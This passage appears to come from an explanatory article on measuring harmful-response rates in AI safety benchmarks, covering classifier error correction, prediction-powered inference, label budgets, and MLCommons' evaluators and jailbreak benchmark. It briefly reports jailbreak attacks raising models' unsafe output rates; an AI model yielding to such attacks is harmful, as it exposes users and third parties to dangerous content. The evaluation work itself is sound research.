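MLCommons concluded that Llama Guard was accurate enough for v0.5, citing an estimated accuracy of 85.6% across the full dataset. With the same weighting, a classifier that never flagged anything would have been about 85% accurate. MLCommons also warned in the paper that the v0.5 grades should not be treated as meaningful signals of a model's safety.

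If these had been simple random samples, the margin of error on the 15.3% would be about 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the unflagged responses. Moving more than 90% of the labels to the unflagged group would have reduced it to about 1.9 points. Auditing mostly flagged responses would have been less useful here, even though more of them are harmful.

The audit was also too small to check each model separately. Its 660 labels for unflagged responses covered thirteen models, or about 51 labels each. If 13% of a model's unflagged responses are harmful, 51 labels give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The audit could therefore show that Llama Guard missed many harmful responses overall, but not whether it missed more from some models than from others.

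### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels and uses the classifier to make them more precise. Researchers label a simple random sample of the benchmark's responses and run the classifier on everything. The estimate, in the version called PPI++, is

p = (share of the sample that people call harmful) + λ × (share flagged in the whole benchmark − share flagged in the sample)

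Suppose the classifier flags 20.4% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 200, people judge 24 responses harmful (12%), and the classifier flags 46 (23%). By chance, the sample has a higher share of flagged responses than the full benchmark, so it probably has a higher share of harmful ones too. With λ = 1, the estimated share of harmful responses in the benchmark is 12% + (20.4% − 23%) = 9.4%.

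λ sets how much weight the estimate gives the classifier. The estimate uses only human labels at λ = 0 and applies the full adjustment at λ = 1, as in the original method. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For a classifier with an FNR of 0.04 and an FPR of 0.12, and a true rate of 10%, the best value is about 0.47, which makes the estimate 12% − 0.47 × 2.6% = 10.8%.

This method handles a poor classifier better than the Rogan–Gladen estimator does, because it never divides by J. If the classifier's flags are uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate comes to depend on the human labels alone. However, the labels have to come from the responses under test. Lee and colleagues simulated a true rate of 50% in the test data and rates from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The original version of the method became biased, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator did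 not.

### How many labels are enough

For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the uncertainty comes from both the benchmark and the labelled data. If the benchmark has n responses, and people have labelled s safe and h harmful ones to estimate the error rates, the approximate variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/s + p² × FNR(1 − FNR)/h] / J²

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate. In the running example, with 1,000 benchmark responses and the 50 safe and 50 harmful labels that Eiras and colleagues used, the corrected rate is 10% plus or minus 10 points. Over 90% of the variance comes from having only 50 safe labels. Without the interval, readers would not know that the true rate could be almost anywhere from 0% to 20%.

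Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using them to decide how to divide the rest. When most responses are safe, the best division usually has far more safe labels than harmful ones. In this example, the variance is lowest with about fifteen safe labels for every harmful one, compared with nine to one in a random sample.

The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen labels it takes to estimate a true rate of 10% to within 3 points, if the classifier has scored a very large number of responses. The two columns use Llama Guard 3's error rates from two tests.

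| Method | Recall 96%, FPR 12% (Eiras and colleagues) | Recall 94%, FPR 2% (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 380 | 380 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator | 600 | 120 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 430 | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 230 | 90 |

With the higher false positive rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator needs more labels than an estimate that ignores the classifier. It is worth using only when the classifier is accurate enough for the task. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tried seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and found that none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. One of the seven was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

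These numbers apply to one model. Comparing ten models with separate labels for each would take ten times as many labels. Estimating the rate to within 1 point instead of 3 would take nine times as many.

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure, about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, for a judge with a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. But in their example the judge flags 30% of the responses, the same as its FPR, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval is narrower because it is cut off there. If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would need about 640 labels for an interval of that width.

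### MLCommons' later evaluators

MLCommons replaced Llama Guard with a group of models in the next version of its benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) describes this version, 1.0, which has 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. Some of the evaluator models are guard models that MLCommons fine-tuned for the benchmark, and others are general language models with grading instructions. The stated reason for the change was that a single off-the-shelf evaluator could be biased, especially towards systems from the company that made it. This was a particular concern with Llama Guard because Meta, which made it, also makes chatbots.

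To fine-tune the evaluators, MLCommons collected several AI systems' responses to its practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three people labelled each response, and MLCommons used the majority's label. It doesn't disclose which models the evaluator uses or how it combines their verdicts, so that developers can't use the evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score. This secrecy reduces the risk of circular grading, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the evaluator's error rates.

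MLCommons chose the combination mainly to minimise the share of harmful responses that the evaluator labels safe, and also to get repeatable results. Most of the models it tests rarely produce harmful responses, so it wanted to be sure of catching those that occur. *AILuminate* acknowledges in its discussion of grading that this choice leads to a high false positive rate, but gives no figure there. It describes evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty MLCommons had observed, and warns that a model's range of possible scores can span more than one grade.

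Most AILuminate grades depend on the ratio of a model's reported rate to that of a reference system. A ratio of 3 or more is "Poor", and one between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good". False alarms don't cancel out in this ratio, although *AILuminate* argues that using the same evaluator for both systems largely offsets the bias. Suppose the evaluator had an FNR of 0.04 and an FPR of 0.12, and the true rates were 1% for the reference system and 3% for another model. The reported rates would be 12.8% and 14.5%, a ratio of 1.13, so a model that deserved "Poor" would get "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a reported rate of 0.1% or less, so a perfectly safe model would typically miss it if the evaluator wrongly flagged even 0.2% of safe responses.

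MLCommons still describes its safety benchmark as using a tuned group of evaluators. It used a new group for its jailbreak benchmark, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues calibrated against human labels (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). These evaluators judge whether a response legitimises or enables harm. Maple and colleagues found that language model judges still tended to label safe responses unsafe, and they excluded one of the twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation in the evaluator.

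Across eight open models, the reported unsafe rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreak attacks. If the evaluator's error rates were the same in both conditions, the true increase would be somewhat larger than the reported 7.57 points, because classifier errors shrink the measured difference. But jailbreaks change how models write, which could change the error rates. If 5% of responses were harmful in both conditions and recall was 96%, a rise in the false positive rate from 6.6% to 14.6% would produce the whole reported increase.

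That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that the attacks had no effect. But three of the larger models showed the opposite pattern, with lower unsafe rates under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list evaluator errors, genuine robustness and refusal of anything resembling a jailbreak among the possible reasons. Auditing responses to plain requests and to attacks separately would help distinguish these explanations.
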